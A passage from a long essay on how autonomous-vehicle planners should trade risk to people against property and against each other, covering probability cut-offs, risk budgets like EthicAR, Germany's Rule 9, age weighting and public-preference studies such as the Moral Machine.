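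A plain cut-off also ignores how many people are at risk. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes rounding the expected violation of a duty instead of the probability. Suppose the planner rounds expected deaths to the nearest 0.0004. A 0.5% chance that the shape is one child comes to 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001 expected deaths, which rounds to zero, so the planner decides on ordinary costs. The same chance of a group of five children comes to 0.0005, which rounds to 0.0004, so the car must swerve. This is better than ignoring both risks, but a tiny difference in expected deaths can still determine whether the car must swerve. Barrington also concedes that someone could split a forbidden risk into many permitted ones, and suggests rounding more finely as an agent takes more risks, which resembles the shrinking allowance that Huemer objected to.

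### One encounter or a million

If the chance that the shape is a child is 0.1%, a planner that ignores chances below 1% treats the shape as a bin and brakes. Over a million such encounters, about 1,000 of the shapes are children, and about 20 of those children die. The chance that none of them dies is roughly one in 500 million.

The utility-based planner also brakes at 0.1%, because swerving every time would cost 2 billion euros, or 100 million for each death prevented. The result is the same 20 deaths. If each swerve wrecked only a 100-euro bin, swerving would cost 5 million euros for each death prevented, and the utility-based planner would swerve. The planner with the cut-off would still brake because it discards the risk regardless of the cost, so cut-offs do most harm where precautions are cheap.

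A driver who hits one such shape while braking has a one in 50,000 chance of killing a child, and few people would call that reckless. But a manufacturer that programs a fleet to do the same can be practically certain that the cars will kill children to avoid damaging dustbins. A rule against knowingly killing people to protect property therefore forbids the program, even though it allows each car's individual choice.

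Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, traces such conflicts to the question of whether the machine acts for the individual driver or for the designers and regulators who control many machines at once. In her example, a car that stays in its lane has a 0.3% chance of killing one person, and one that changes lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing two. Many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people, and Thoma thinks that is reasonable for a single choice. Over 100,000 such choices, staying in lane would kill about 300 people, while changing lanes would kill about 200, with about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250. A designer can therefore be almost certain that changing lanes will kill fewer people.

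The designer's view seems right for a car, because the designer makes the choice for every car at once. On this view, the designer should multiply out small risks rather than ignore them, but the car shouldn't swerve every time, since the utility threshold is the same for one encounter as for a million.

Thoma's figures depend on the encounters being independent, which is doubtful for cars that share software. If the software gives a 0.1% chance of being a child to a kind of shape that is a child 1% of the time, every car makes the same mistake. About 200 children would die in a million of those encounters, instead of 20.

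### A limit on risk

A *chance constraint* limits the probability or expected amount of a harm instead of banning all risk of it. The machine may take some risk, but it may not exceed the limit to save property.

The limit can apply to a single encounter. If the car may not cause more than 0.0002 expected deaths, it may brake into the shape only when p is 1% or less, however much the museum piece is worth. Unlike a cut-off, the limit still has the car weigh smaller risks against property damage, so it would still swerve into the 100-euro bin at p = 0.1%.

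The limit can also apply to a whole fleet. Suppose regulators allow five expected deaths in a million encounters at p = 0.1%. The cars may brake in 250,000 of those encounters and must swerve in the other 750,000. Swerving costs 1.5 billion euros in total and prevents 15 expected deaths, or 100 million euros per death prevented.

A fleet-wide limit on expected deaths could let a robot hit a child to save a valuable object. Braking into a shape that is certainly a child adds 0.02 expected deaths, which the fleet could offset by swerving into dustbins in 1,000 more of the doubtful encounters, at a cost of 2 million euros. If swerving away from the child would destroy a museum piece worth 3 million euros, the cheapest way to stay within the limit is to hit the child and wreck 1,000 more rows of dustbins. A designer who wants to protect each child as well as limit total deaths needs a second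 limit that applies to single encounters.

### EthicAR, a driving agent with a risk budget

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a driving agent called EthicAR under a limit of this kind. It learns by trial and error in a simulator, choosing a target speed and position that conventional controllers turn into steering and braking. It earns reward for keeping up its speed, progressing smoothly and arriving. It loses 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for leaving the road.

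A separate score, the risk cost, measures danger to everyone nearby. For each road user, the software multiplies the probability of a collision by the likely harm and takes the highest value along the planned path. The harm depends on the change in speed, which is greater for the lighter party. The risk cost gives equal weight to the average risk, the differences between people's risks, and the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. If the software were unsure whether a shape was a child, the last term would count the child's possible injury in full at any probability, much as lexical priority does. Other terms could still outweigh it.

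The budget caps the expected total risk cost over a drive, with later costs counting for less. Li and Okhrin tried budgets of 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0, which are scores rather than numbers of deaths. During training, a multiplier on the risk cost adjusts to how far the agent is over or under budget:

maximise over driving policies, minimise over λ ≥ 0: J − λ(D − η)

Here J is the expected reward, D the expected risk cost, η the budget and λ the multiplier. λ rises while D is above η, which penalizes risk more heavily, and falls when D is below η.

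Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the risk cost is nearly always close to zero and the agent learns little from it. Li and Okhrin therefore made the agent revisit the moments it had predicted least accurately more often than the rest. They trained each agent for 1.5 million steps on 1,300 scenarios from real traffic recordings and tested it on 75 new ones.

| Agent | Average risk to others | Average risk to its own car |
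|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no risk cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Risk cost subtracted from the reward, no budget | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| EthicAR, budget 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.031 |
| EthicAR, budget 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.031 |
| EthicAR, budget 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.029 |

A tighter budget reduced the risk to others, and the strictest version cut it by 82% compared with the agent that had no risk cost. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation about as large as the average in most rows. In training with a budget of 1.0, only the full EthicAR agent stayed within the budget, while versions without the extra practice on difficult moments, or without a memory of earlier observations, exceeded it. In one test scene, EthicAR had the right of way but yielded to a car that turned into its path, while the reward-only agent and the version without the extra practice both crashed.

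### A rule or a disguised price

A risk budget implies a rate of exchange between risk and other goals. Once λ settles, EthicAR maximises reward minus λ times risk, which is the form of a utility calculation. In the fleet example, a limit of five deaths likewise implied a price of 100 million euros for each further death prevented.

A fleet budget still differs from a price that a designer sets in advance. If swerving becomes more expensive, deaths may rise under a fixed price, but under a fixed budget the permitted number of deaths stays the same and the price rises. A fleet budget therefore limits total deaths while acting as a price in each encounter. A limit on each encounter is closer to an ordinary rule, because no saving elsewhere can justify exceeding it.

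EthicAR's budget is the looser kind. It shapes the agent's behavior during training, but nothing checks it on the road, and the agent can exceed it on a particular drive if its average is low enough. EthicAR did better than the agent without a budget, but this is weak evidence that budgets work better than penalties, because Li and Okhrin report only one weighting of the risk penalty for that agent, and a higher weighting might have done as well.

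### The cost of false alarms

Li and Okhrin assumed that EthicAR's perception was reliable, so their tests don't show how it would treat a shape with a 0.1% chance of being a child. On a real street, nearly all of a car's reactions to such shapes would be false alarms. Even at a 1% chance, with calibrated scores, 99 of every 100 swerves would wreck a row of dustbins to avoid an obstacle that was itself only a bin. Preventing one death would take 5,000 such swerves and cost 10 million euros.

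Emergency braking costs less than a swerve into dustbins, so it should begin at a much lower probability. In the running case, braking before hitting a child would reduce the child's risk of death from about 30% to 2%. Braking is therefore worth 0.28 × 10 million = 2.8 million euros if the shape is a child. If a needless stop costs 100 euros, including an allowance for sore necks and the occasional rear-end crash, the car should brake hard when p is above about one in 28,000. At that threshold, it would make about 28,000 needless stops for every child. The true cost of a needless stop would probably be higher, because passengers who experience several a day may switch the system off.

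Tests that include only real emergencies can hide false alarms, because a model that brakes indiscriminately, as one of Luo and colleagues' models did, can score well on them. But measures against false alarms can be dangerous too. Uber's test car in Tempe had a one-second delay. If the car in the running case had the same delay in addition to its 0.2 s reaction time, it would travel 16.8 m before it began to brake. The shape is 12.8 m away, so the car would hit it at full speed.

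## When hitting the object endangers someone else

In the running case, swerving into the dustbins does 2,000 euros of damage and hurts nobody. If a wall stood there instead, swerving would still do 2,000 euros of damage, but hitting the wall at 14 m/s would also give the car's one occupant a 1% chance of dying. That figure is illustrative, like the 2% risk to the child.

### The wall case

A planner that minimises expected harm still swerves, by a much smaller margin.

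| Action | Risk of death | Damage (euros) | Expected harm (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake into the child | 2% for the child | None | 200,000 |
| Swerve into the wall | 1% for the occupant | 2,000 | 102,000 |

The totals here differ by a factor of two, compared with 100 for the dustbins, so rough estimates are no longer good enough. If the child's risk of death is really 0.3%, braking scores only 30,000 and the car hits the child. It also hits the child if a second occupant faces the same 1% risk, because swerving then scores 202,000. If the car is unsure whether the shape is a child, it swerves only when the probability is above 51% (102,000 / 200,000), up from 1% with the dustbins.

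"People before property" can't settle this choice, because both actions endanger a person. The rule-based planners described earlier still produce answers, but more or less by accident. Gerdes and Thornton's rules leave out the occupants, so the car would swerve even if the wall were certain to kill the person inside. The rulebook based on the energy a car transfers to human bodies may give the opposite answer. A 75 kg occupant who stops from 14 m/s loses 7,350 joules (½ × 75 × 14²), mostly through the seat belt and airbag. The child absorbs about 260 joules, so a planner that counted both would hit the child.

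The people at risk may also be some distance away. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving noted that property damage could cause an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid. It admitted that such cases cast doubt on a general rule of sacrificing property first, but adopted the rule because cars could not yet predict these consequences and the simple rule would prevent the most harm. This is reasonable for a car that can't distinguish a substation from other buildings, but less reasonable if the car's map marks the substation.

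### The tunnel problem

Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University, described a harsher case in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). A driverless car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a mountain road when a child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can hit and kill the child, or steer into the wall beside the tunnel and kill its occupant. A planner that values every life at 10 million euros would count the two deaths equally and hit the child because the car would cost less to repair, though hardly anyone would want repair costs to decide the matter.

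Millar thinks the tunnel problem has no correct answer, so any answer that a designer imposes on every car is arbitrary. He thinks the occupant should decide, just as a cancer patient decides whether to have chemotherapy and a dying patient decides whether to accept resuscitation. Overriding those patients would be paternalistic, and he thinks it is also paternalistic for a designer to decide when a car will kill its occupant. Under his proposal, a very old driver might always choose to save the child, while most people might choose not to swerve. He accepts that a car can't consult its occupants about everything, so designers would ask only about the most serious choices, much as hospitals seek explicit consent for some treatments and assume it for others.

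The Ethics Commission shared part of this worry. In its example, a car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead, and the only way to avoid them is to drive over a cliff. A human driver can choose whether to risk dying. A programmer who settles the matter in advance makes that life-or-death decision for the driver, even if the decision is ethically correct. The commission also saw a risk of paternalism if the state prescribed the answer.

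But the medical comparison leaves out the child. A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only their own life, while an occupant who tells the car never to swerve makes a life-or-death decision for a child who had no say in it. The comparison therefore supports the part of the proposal that lets the old driver accept more danger, but not the part that lets anyone else pass danger on.

Kirchmair objects that private individuals, like companies, have no right to make life-or-death decisions except in emergencies, for example when their own lives are at stake. An occupant in the tunnel case is in such an emergency, but an owner who picks a setting months earlier is not. Another objection comes from John Rawls's political philosophy. According to *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, answers to fundamental political questions must in principle be acceptable to every reasonable citizen, so they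 cannot depend on any one religion or philosophy. The child's parents could reasonably reject a setting based on the car owner's private convictions.

The setting also has practical problems. Two occupants may disagree, and one of them may be a child. In the wall case, the occupant would also have to state, as a number, how much risk of death they would accept to spare a stranger a 2% risk. Few people could do that with any confidence.

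### Approving of a car and riding in it

If occupants did choose, many would probably protect themselves. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2016) reports six online studies. Participants approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted other people to buy them, but they themselves preferred cars that protect passengers at all costs.

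In one study, participants rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each of two cars. One would minimise casualties, even if that meant killing the participant and a family member riding along. The other would protect its passengers, even if that meant killing 10 or 20 pedestrians. Participants praised the first car but did not especially want to own it. They also expected future cars to be less likely to sacrifice passengers than they thought cars should be.

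Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone is tempted to buy a car that protects its passengers while other people buy cars that would sacrifice theirs to save others. The usual remedy is a law that binds everyone. In a study of 376 people, participants again rated the sacrifice as highly moral, whether a human or an algorithm made it. Yet participants in the research disapproved of enforcing it by law and said they would be less willing to buy a car under such a law. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that regulation could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. Suppose driverless cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and a law on sacrificing passengers would prevent five more a year. If the law delayed the cars by one year, making up the loss would take 200 years.

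Those figures are invented, and the warning assumes that people will do what they say. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) advises against drawing early conclusions from such surveys, which may not reflect reality. The purchase question also asked about the certain deaths of the participant and a relative. Someone who would never buy a car that might sacrifice a family member could still accept a 1% risk to spare a child a 2% risk. Passengers who hail a driverless taxi don't choose its planner, so reluctance to buy matters less for taxis.

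### German rule 9

In unavoidable accidents that put people at risk, Rule 9 of the Ethics Commission's report strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. In the wall case, the planner may not favour the child for being four years old. It may still compare a 2% risk with a 1% risk, since these are estimates of what each collision would do.

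The rule also prohibits "offsetting" victims against one another. The commission followed a 2006 judgment about hijacked aircraft, in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would treat them as instruments. Under a strict reading, the car could not steer its occupant into the wall to save the child.

But rule 9 adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, and the commission explains why with the example of compulsory vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and it lowers the risk for everyone, so it is in the interest even of those it harms. By the same argument, a planner that lowers the risk to every road user equally is acceptable while the victims are still unknown.

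The wall case fits this argument fairly well. Someone who did not know if they would be the child or the occupant would prefer a 1% risk to a 2% one. Kirchmair makes a similar argument for protecting the larger of two groups, using Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing their own position. He adds that a car usually compares chances of avoiding harm, which is very different from deliberately shooting down an airliner full of passengers. The argument is weakest on the condition of "equal measure", because if cars swerve, people who drive everywhere bear more of the risk and people who walk get more of the benefit.

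That imbalance is easier to accept given the last part of rule 9, under which people involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who are not involved. The occupant is involved because they set a heavy car in motion, while someone on the pavement plainly is not. The commission does not say whether a child in the road counts as involved, but a child on foot creates hardly any of the danger. If the child counts as uninvolved, the car may not hit the child to protect its occupant and should hit the wall instead.

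The answer may change if the car would hit scaffolding and the 1% risk would fall on a builder. The expected harm is still 102,000 euros, so a utility-based planner treats the two cases alike. But the builder is as uninvolved as the child, and swerving would endanger someone who was not in the car's path, so Rule 9 could well forbid it.

The commission's principles conflict in the tunnel case. It says that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others, even if that is the only way to save them. Yet a car that kills the child to save its occupant seems to do what the last part of rule 9 forbids. The commission admitted that it had not agreed on every such question, particularly when several people are already in danger and the car could at least reduce the number of deaths. The conflict is milder in the wall case, because a 1% risk is a small sacrifice.

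Germany's 2021 Act adopted rule 9's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics but, as Kirchmair points out, contains no general ban on offsetting victims. The adopted ban is now in the Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909). It applies to endangering lives, so it covers the wall case even though both people will probably survive.

A 2022 decree filled one gap with the "Mercedes rule", named after the company whose representative had said its cars would put their owners' safety ahead of that of others, such as pedestrians. Under the decree, a car may not put the protection of its occupants ahead of the protection of people outside it. In the wall case, the planner therefore may not treat the occupant's 1% risk as more important than the child's 2% risk. A planner that gives both people equal weight will swerve. It is less clear whether the law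 would stop a manufacturer from building a car that always brakes in a straight line, whoever is in danger.

### Whether a child counts for more than an adult

None of this gives the child extra weight, although surveys have found that people prefer to spare the young. The simplest argument for extra weight is that a child who dies loses more years of life than an adult does. With the earlier life-year figures, a four-year-old counts for 19.5 million euros and a 40-year-old occupant for 10 million, so braking into the child scores 390,000 instead of 200,000.

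The extra weight doesn't change the decision in the wall case, because the car would swerve anyway. It would matter if the wall were more dangerous. If both lives count equally, the planner swerves as long as the occupant's risk of death is below about 2%. If it weights lives by years remaining, the limit rises to 3.9% for the 40-year-old and to 19% for an occupant with eight years left. The older occupant could then face almost a one-in-five chance of death to spare a child a 2% risk, which is hard to defend as fair.

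One argument from fairness is that the child has the stronger claim to go on living because the child has lived only four years and the occupant 40. Since this argument is based on years lived rather than years ahead, it would protect a child with a short life expectancy as much as a healthy one. It gives much less guidance on a choice between a child of four and a student of 20, and no clear way to decide how much extra risk to the older person is justified by a given reduction in risk to the younger.

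It also matters that the child never accepted the danger. The occupant chose to travel by car and benefits from the journey, while a four-year-old understands neither the benefit nor the risk. This is the most convincing of the arguments, but it does not really depend on age. It would also favour many adult pedestrians, and it would not count against a six-year-old being driven to school. The rule against sacrificing uninvolved people covers most of this argument without referring to age.

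On the other side, people usually take equal worth to mean that a person's claim not to be killed does not weaken with age. If a planner counts remaining years, it is also not obvious why it should consider only age. Women tend to live longer than men, and rich people longer than poor people, so the same reasoning would favour them as well. A defender might reply that age is different, because everyone is young once and a rule that favours children treats people equally over a whole lifetime. But someone who is 70 today grew up before driverless cars, so the rule would put them at greater risk without ever having protected them.

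There are precedents for using personal characteristics in life-and-death decisions. In *Enter Technico*, a review of a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, Hölzer (2025) notes that the book covers triage in the French Revolutionary Wars, on the *Titanic* and during the Covid-19 pandemic. But most triage is about whom to help when there isn't enough help for everybody. A car that steers into somebody injures them, and Foot thought the duty not to injure was stricter than the duty to help. So a reason to give a child the last place in a lifeboat is not necessarily a reason to drive an adult into a wall.

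Hölzer adds that current systems cannot reliably detect age, and detectors do often label children as adults. A planner that gave double weight to harm to anyone classified as a child would leave many children without the extra protection and give it to some short adults.

### Age as information

A planner can use age to predict the outcome of a collision without treating it as a measure of worth. One test is to compare two people of different ages who have the same probability of the same injury. If the planner still gives one of them priority, it values them differently; otherwise, it was using age only for prediction.

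Such predictions can change the decision. Suppose that hitting the wall gives the occupant a 10% risk of serious injury. At the speed of the running case, the risk to the person in the road is about 8% on the adult curve and about 13% on the child curve for a metre-tall child. A planner that uses the adult curve for everyone will hit the child, while one that uses the child curve for children will swerve, even though both value the occupant and the child equally. The same reasoning would protect a frail old person, so it does not depend on a hidden preference for the young. A car can also slow down earlier if it predicts that a child will dart sideways.

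Rule 9's ban on distinctions by "physical constitution" could, if read literally, rule out even this. The EU's 2022 regulation forbids weighting by personal characteristics but also requires the car to consider how vulnerable road users are. These two requirements are compatible if fragility may affect the estimate of an injury but not the value placed on the injured person.

Detectors miss children more often than adults, so ignoring age would not treat children equally either. Hölzer explains that to correct this, developers have to label children as children and measure detection results for them separately. A rule that kept age out of the data as well as the final choice would hide the problem.

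### A planner that shares out risk

The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues designed does not use age or any other personal characteristic. It is meant to share risk fairly between the people in the car and those outside it, and it works in four steps.

It begins by generating many possible paths and estimating the risk that each would impose on every road user. A neural network predicts where the others will go, with a spread of likely positions around the most probable one, and from this the planner calculates the probability p of a collision. It then estimates the harm H on a scale from 0 to 1. H rises with the change in speed that the person would undergo, which is greater for the lighter party, and depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Pedestrians and cyclists have a different curve from people inside vehicles. The risk to a person on path u is the highest value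 that the product reaches at any moment:

R(u) = max (p × H)

Next, the planner sorts the paths into four levels of validity, partly by whether they stay below a maximum acceptable risk. For example, it stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would be too risky. It may choose a path above the maximum only if every other path is worse.

Then it scores each path in the best available level. The score normally covers risk, comfort and progress, but in an unavoidable collision it covers only risk. It follows the path with the lowest score for one time step, then starts again.

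The risk part of the cost combines several principles:

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

J_B is the average risk across all road users, and J_E is the average difference between one person's risk and another's. J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. J_R is a discount for people responsible for creating the risk, and each w is a weight. The table applies the first three terms to the wall case. It measures harm by the risk of death, although the planner's scale reflects the probability of serious injury.

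| Principle | Brake into the child | Swerve into the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Difference in risk | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Greatest harm | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.050 | 0.025 |

All three principles favour hitting the wall, but they disagree if the child may run clear. Suppose the braking car has only a 40% chance of hitting the child. The utility-based planner now brakes, because 0.4 × 200,000 is 80,000, which is less than 102,000. The average risk and the difference in risk also favour braking. The greatest possible harm is unchanged, however, and still favours swerving. With equal weights, this is enough to make the planner that combines the three principles swerve whenever the chance of hitting the child is above 17%.

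Geisslinger and colleagues recognised that ignoring probability gives this principle a lot of influence, so they shrink the greatest harm by raising it to a power γ of at least 1. With γ = 2, the threshold rises from 17% to 49%, close to the utility-based planner's 51%. The choice of γ can therefore determine whether the car protects the worst-off person or minimises total risk.

The responsibility discount can count against the occupant as well as against a child who has broken a traffic rule. The planner assigns every motorised road user a small share of responsibility based on their vehicle's mass, however they behave. Even if the child were half responsible, the planner would still choose the wall, because the discount affects only the average risk.

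The planner averages the risk over the number of people, but the published formula does not divide the discount by that number. With two people, a responsibility above one half would make the child's term negative and so reward risk to the child. Geisslinger and colleagues say the planner should never try to increase anyone's risk without a benefit, so they presumably meant to divide both.

### What the simulations showed

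Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. The 2,000 simulated scenarios included city streets, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous.

Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison focused on the 100 highest values for each group of road users. The car's own risk was about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but risks to others were clearly lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. Where the ethical planner shifted risk from them to the car, their risk fell by more than the car's rose.

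The injuries in the simulated crashes were less encouraging, because the total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes. They may be right, but the ethical planner was bound to do well on the estimates it was minimising, so the injuries are the better test. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights only as an example, and left the final weights and the maximum acceptable risk for society to decide.

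### When the principles conflict

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, they objected that some of its principles have been taken out of context and may directly conflict in some scenarios. The greatest-harm principle is an obvious candidate for the first complaint, because it comes from Rawls, who was concerned with the basic institutions of a society and not with decisions made just before a crash.

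Suppose the car in the wall case could also scrape along the wall and still hit the child, giving the child and the occupant each a 2% risk of death. This is plainly worse than braking straight ahead, because it endangers the occupant without helping the child. The planner still ranks it higher because it makes their risks equal. The average risk rises from 0.010 to 0.020, but the difference in risk falls from 0.020 to zero, so the total with equal weights drops from 0.050 to 0.040.

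Geisslinger and colleagues partly answer this in the original paper, where they argue that no single principle is enough for a fair distribution of risk and that the public should agree on the weights. Weights can settle conflicts between principles, and with two people this conflict disappears if equality has less than half the weight of average risk. But a member of the public who asked for "equal" weights would be unlikely to foresee that the car might endanger its occupant without making anyone else safer. A safer design would first discard any path if another would be safer for someone and no more dangerous for anyone else.

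### Whose view of the risk

Tolksdorf and colleagues raised a different objection in 2026. They argue that two road users can face different risks from the same encounter, partly because a collision may injure one more than the other and partly because they have different information. A car that overtakes and cuts in may have a clear view of the slower vehicle, while the slower driver has the car in a blind spot and cannot tell what it will do. A planner that calculates risk only from its own information will miss this difference in risk.

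They say that Geisslinger and colleagues' planner ignores both differences. That seems too harsh about injuries, since the planner's harm formula distinguishes between a heavy car and a light pedestrian. The criticism is fair about knowledge, because the planner models the car's uncertainty about other people but not their uncertainty about the car.

In the wall case, a planner that considers only the car's risk brakes and hits the child. One that considers only other people's risk swerves, even if the wall is certain to kill the occupant. If a planner averages the two risks, it swerves at a 1% risk but would no longer swerve at about 2%.

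In the simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, the purely altruistic planner did worst on overall risk. It put the car in significant danger, often without protecting others much better than averaging did.

The car's driving also depended on how well other road users could predict its movements. When they could predict them well, the averaging planner accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles, but when they could not, it slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind both vehicles. This evidence is limited because Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other road users' uncertainty by hand and the simulated vehicles did not react to the car.

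The child in the running example has too little time for this to matter much, but it matters more for someone standing beside the wall. That person sees a car travelling in its own lane and has no reason to move, so a sudden swerve endangers them more than a planner would estimate if it assumed they could see the swerve coming.

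## What people choose and whom they blame

Geisslinger and colleagues left the final weights in their planner for society to decide. Researchers have tried to find out what people would decide, usually by showing them two possible victims and asking which one the car should hit. Others have asked people how much blame a robot deserves for its choice. Very few of these experiments include a choice between a person and an object, as in the running case.

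### Choosing a lane in virtual reality

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, did include it. They used headsets to put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles came out of fog, one in each lane, and the driver picked a lane with the arrow keys. The car had no brakes and the keys stopped working about 15 m before impact, so nobody could avoid choosing. Drivers had 4 s to decide in one set of trials and 1 s in another.

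The 17 obstacles included inanimate objects, animals, adults, children and groups, and the researchers added an empty lane as a check. These 18 options make 153 pairs. Long sessions in a headset cause nausea, so each person drove only nine trials at each speed. After excluding four people, the researchers had 909 trials at each speed, or about six for each pair. Six trials are too few to draw firm conclusions about any one pair, such as a boy and a particular object, so they pooled everyone's choices and fitted models to all the pairs together.

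Their main model gives each obstacle a single number, which they call its value of life, although the objects get one too. Apart from two small corrections for the lanes, the probability that a driver spares obstacle A and hits obstacle B is

P(spare A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v_A − v_B))

where v_A and v_B are the two values. This is the logistic curve that injury researchers use, with a difference in value in place of speed. When drivers had 4 s, the boy's value was 2.76 and the man's was 2.12. The difference is 0.64, so the model predicts that a driver will spare the boy in 1 / (1 + e^−0.64) = 65.5% of cases.

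Sütfeld and colleagues compared this model with a more detailed one and a cruder one, testing each on trials they had not used to fit it.

| Model | Numbers to fit | Correct predictions, 4 s | Correct predictions, 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate number for each pair | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| One value for each obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| One value for each of five categories | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

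The detailed model did worst because it had to estimate a separate number for each pair from about six trials. Surprisingly, the crude model did almost as well as the one with a value for each obstacle. It used only five categories (an empty lane, objects, animals, single people and groups), so it gave the boy and the man the same value. This reduced accuracy only slightly, because most pairs mixed categories and because a preference of 65.5% is mild. Even a model that includes that preference will be wrong in about a third of such trials. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for putting people above objects than for putting children above adults, though Sütfeld and colleagues expected age to matter in a larger sample.

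The 91.6% figure slightly overstates how well the model predicts choices, because three of the four excluded participants had chosen against its predictions in more than half of their trials. Including them would have lowered the figure to about 89% at worst. A single value per obstacle can also miss how people choose between particular pairs. The man's value was higher than the woman's, yet drivers hit the man in four of the five trials between the two. With so few trials, that could easily be chance.

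A more serious limit is that the results can't show whether people weigh harms or follow a rule. The two approaches lead to different choices only when the risk is small or the object is very costly, and the experiment didn't vary risk or cost. The sample was also unusual, since most participants were university students or visitors to a philosophy conference, and 76 of the 105 were men.

### One second to decide

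The researchers used trials with one empty lane to estimate how often people pressed the wrong key. Drivers with 4 s hit the only obstacle in 2.8% of these trials, and drivers with 1 s hit it in 12.0%. With 1 s, the fitted values also spread over only half the range, as one would expect if more of the choices were mistakes.

Slow reactions alone do not explain the mistakes. They would have left more drivers in the lane where they started, but the drivers with 1 s showed no such tendency. Drivers with 4 s were somewhat reluctant to change lanes when two obstacles had similar values, perhaps because they felt less guilty about an outcome they had not steered towards. This reluctance was far too weak to affect a choice between a person and an object.

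Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that a machine can make much better decisions than a person when time is very short. The car in the running case must turn the wheel within about 0.3 s, so a human driver would probably do worse than 12%. But the virtual drivers were pressing unfamiliar keys, and they could see clearly what was in front of them. A car whose detector misses one child in four may lose its advantage to detection errors.

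In a published commentary, Keeling objected that the approach lets snap judgements settle what a car ought to do, even though critical thinking breaks down under the pressure of a collision. *Response* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2018) replied that people given 4 seconds to choose had chosen too consistently for their thinking to have broken down, and that people given 1 second had shown a similar pattern. This is a fair answer to the claim that the choices were arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they were right, because people can agree on a mistake. It is also somewhat at odds with the original paper, which took the inconsistent choices at 1 second as a sign that people are "ill-equipped to make moral decisions quickly".

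Keeling also objected that the researchers had inferred particularism from evidence that people's intuitions shift with context. Particularism is the view that what is right depends on the details of each case and not on general principles. The researchers replied that they had drawn only the practical lesson that anyone who wants to know how people judge collisions should test them in something like a collision.

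### Whether the presentation matters

Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) found in *How does the method change what we measure?* that showing people a realistic scene instead of a questionnaire made little difference to their choices, although that lesson would predict otherwise. In the first study, 85 people chose between single people or animals, either in a headset with about 4 s per choice or at an ordinary screen with no time limit. Each person saw both a realistic street and a plain version that described the obstacles in words. In the second study, 93 people all wore headsets and had either about 4 s or less than 2 s per choice.

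Across all these conditions, participants saved children in about 90% of cases, females in about 60% and elderly people in about 10%. These rates depended much more on who the victim was than on the method. The method had its largest effect in the second study, where realistic scenes led participants to value elderly people more.

The 90% is not directly comparable with the 65.5% from 2017, which is a prediction for a boy against a man. The 2019 choices also set children against elderly people and, in the first study, animals. The participants averaged 23 years old in one study and 21 in the other, so they were mostly judging people far from their own age. Sütfeld and colleagues note that several other studies also found strong tendencies to spare the young and larger groups. In virtual driving, the number of people at risk seems to matter more than whether they are on a pavement or whether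 saving them means sacrificing the driver.

A newer experiment, reported in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025), found a somewhat larger effect of presentation. It had 204 people rate from 1 to 5 how relevant each of ten considerations was to what an empty car should do, rather than choose whom to hit. About half the participants saw black-and-white drawings and the rest saw colour animations.

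When the risk of injury was high, physical harm scored 4.54 with drawings and 4.63 with animations, while damage to the car scored 2.01 and 2.34. When the risk was low, damage to the car scored 3.8 with drawings and 3.1 with animations. Gros and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards minimising harm. A simpler explanation is that animation makes a scene look more dangerous. Half of those who saw animations recognised the low-risk scenes as low-risk, compared with 60% of those who saw drawings. The two groups also took part about a year apart, and nearly all the participants were students or doctoral candidates, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

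Even when injury was likely, people did not call damage to the car wholly irrelevant. This is compatible with both a utility-based approach and a ranking that uses property to break ties. The list of considerations did not include other people's property, such as the dustbins or the museum piece. Some participants in both groups proposed adding damage to the surroundings.

### The Moral Machine

The largest study by far, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), used an online game to collect 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Each session presented 13 dilemmas in which a driverless car could either stay on course or swerve. Either option would kill between one and five characters, and players clicked on the outcome they preferred.

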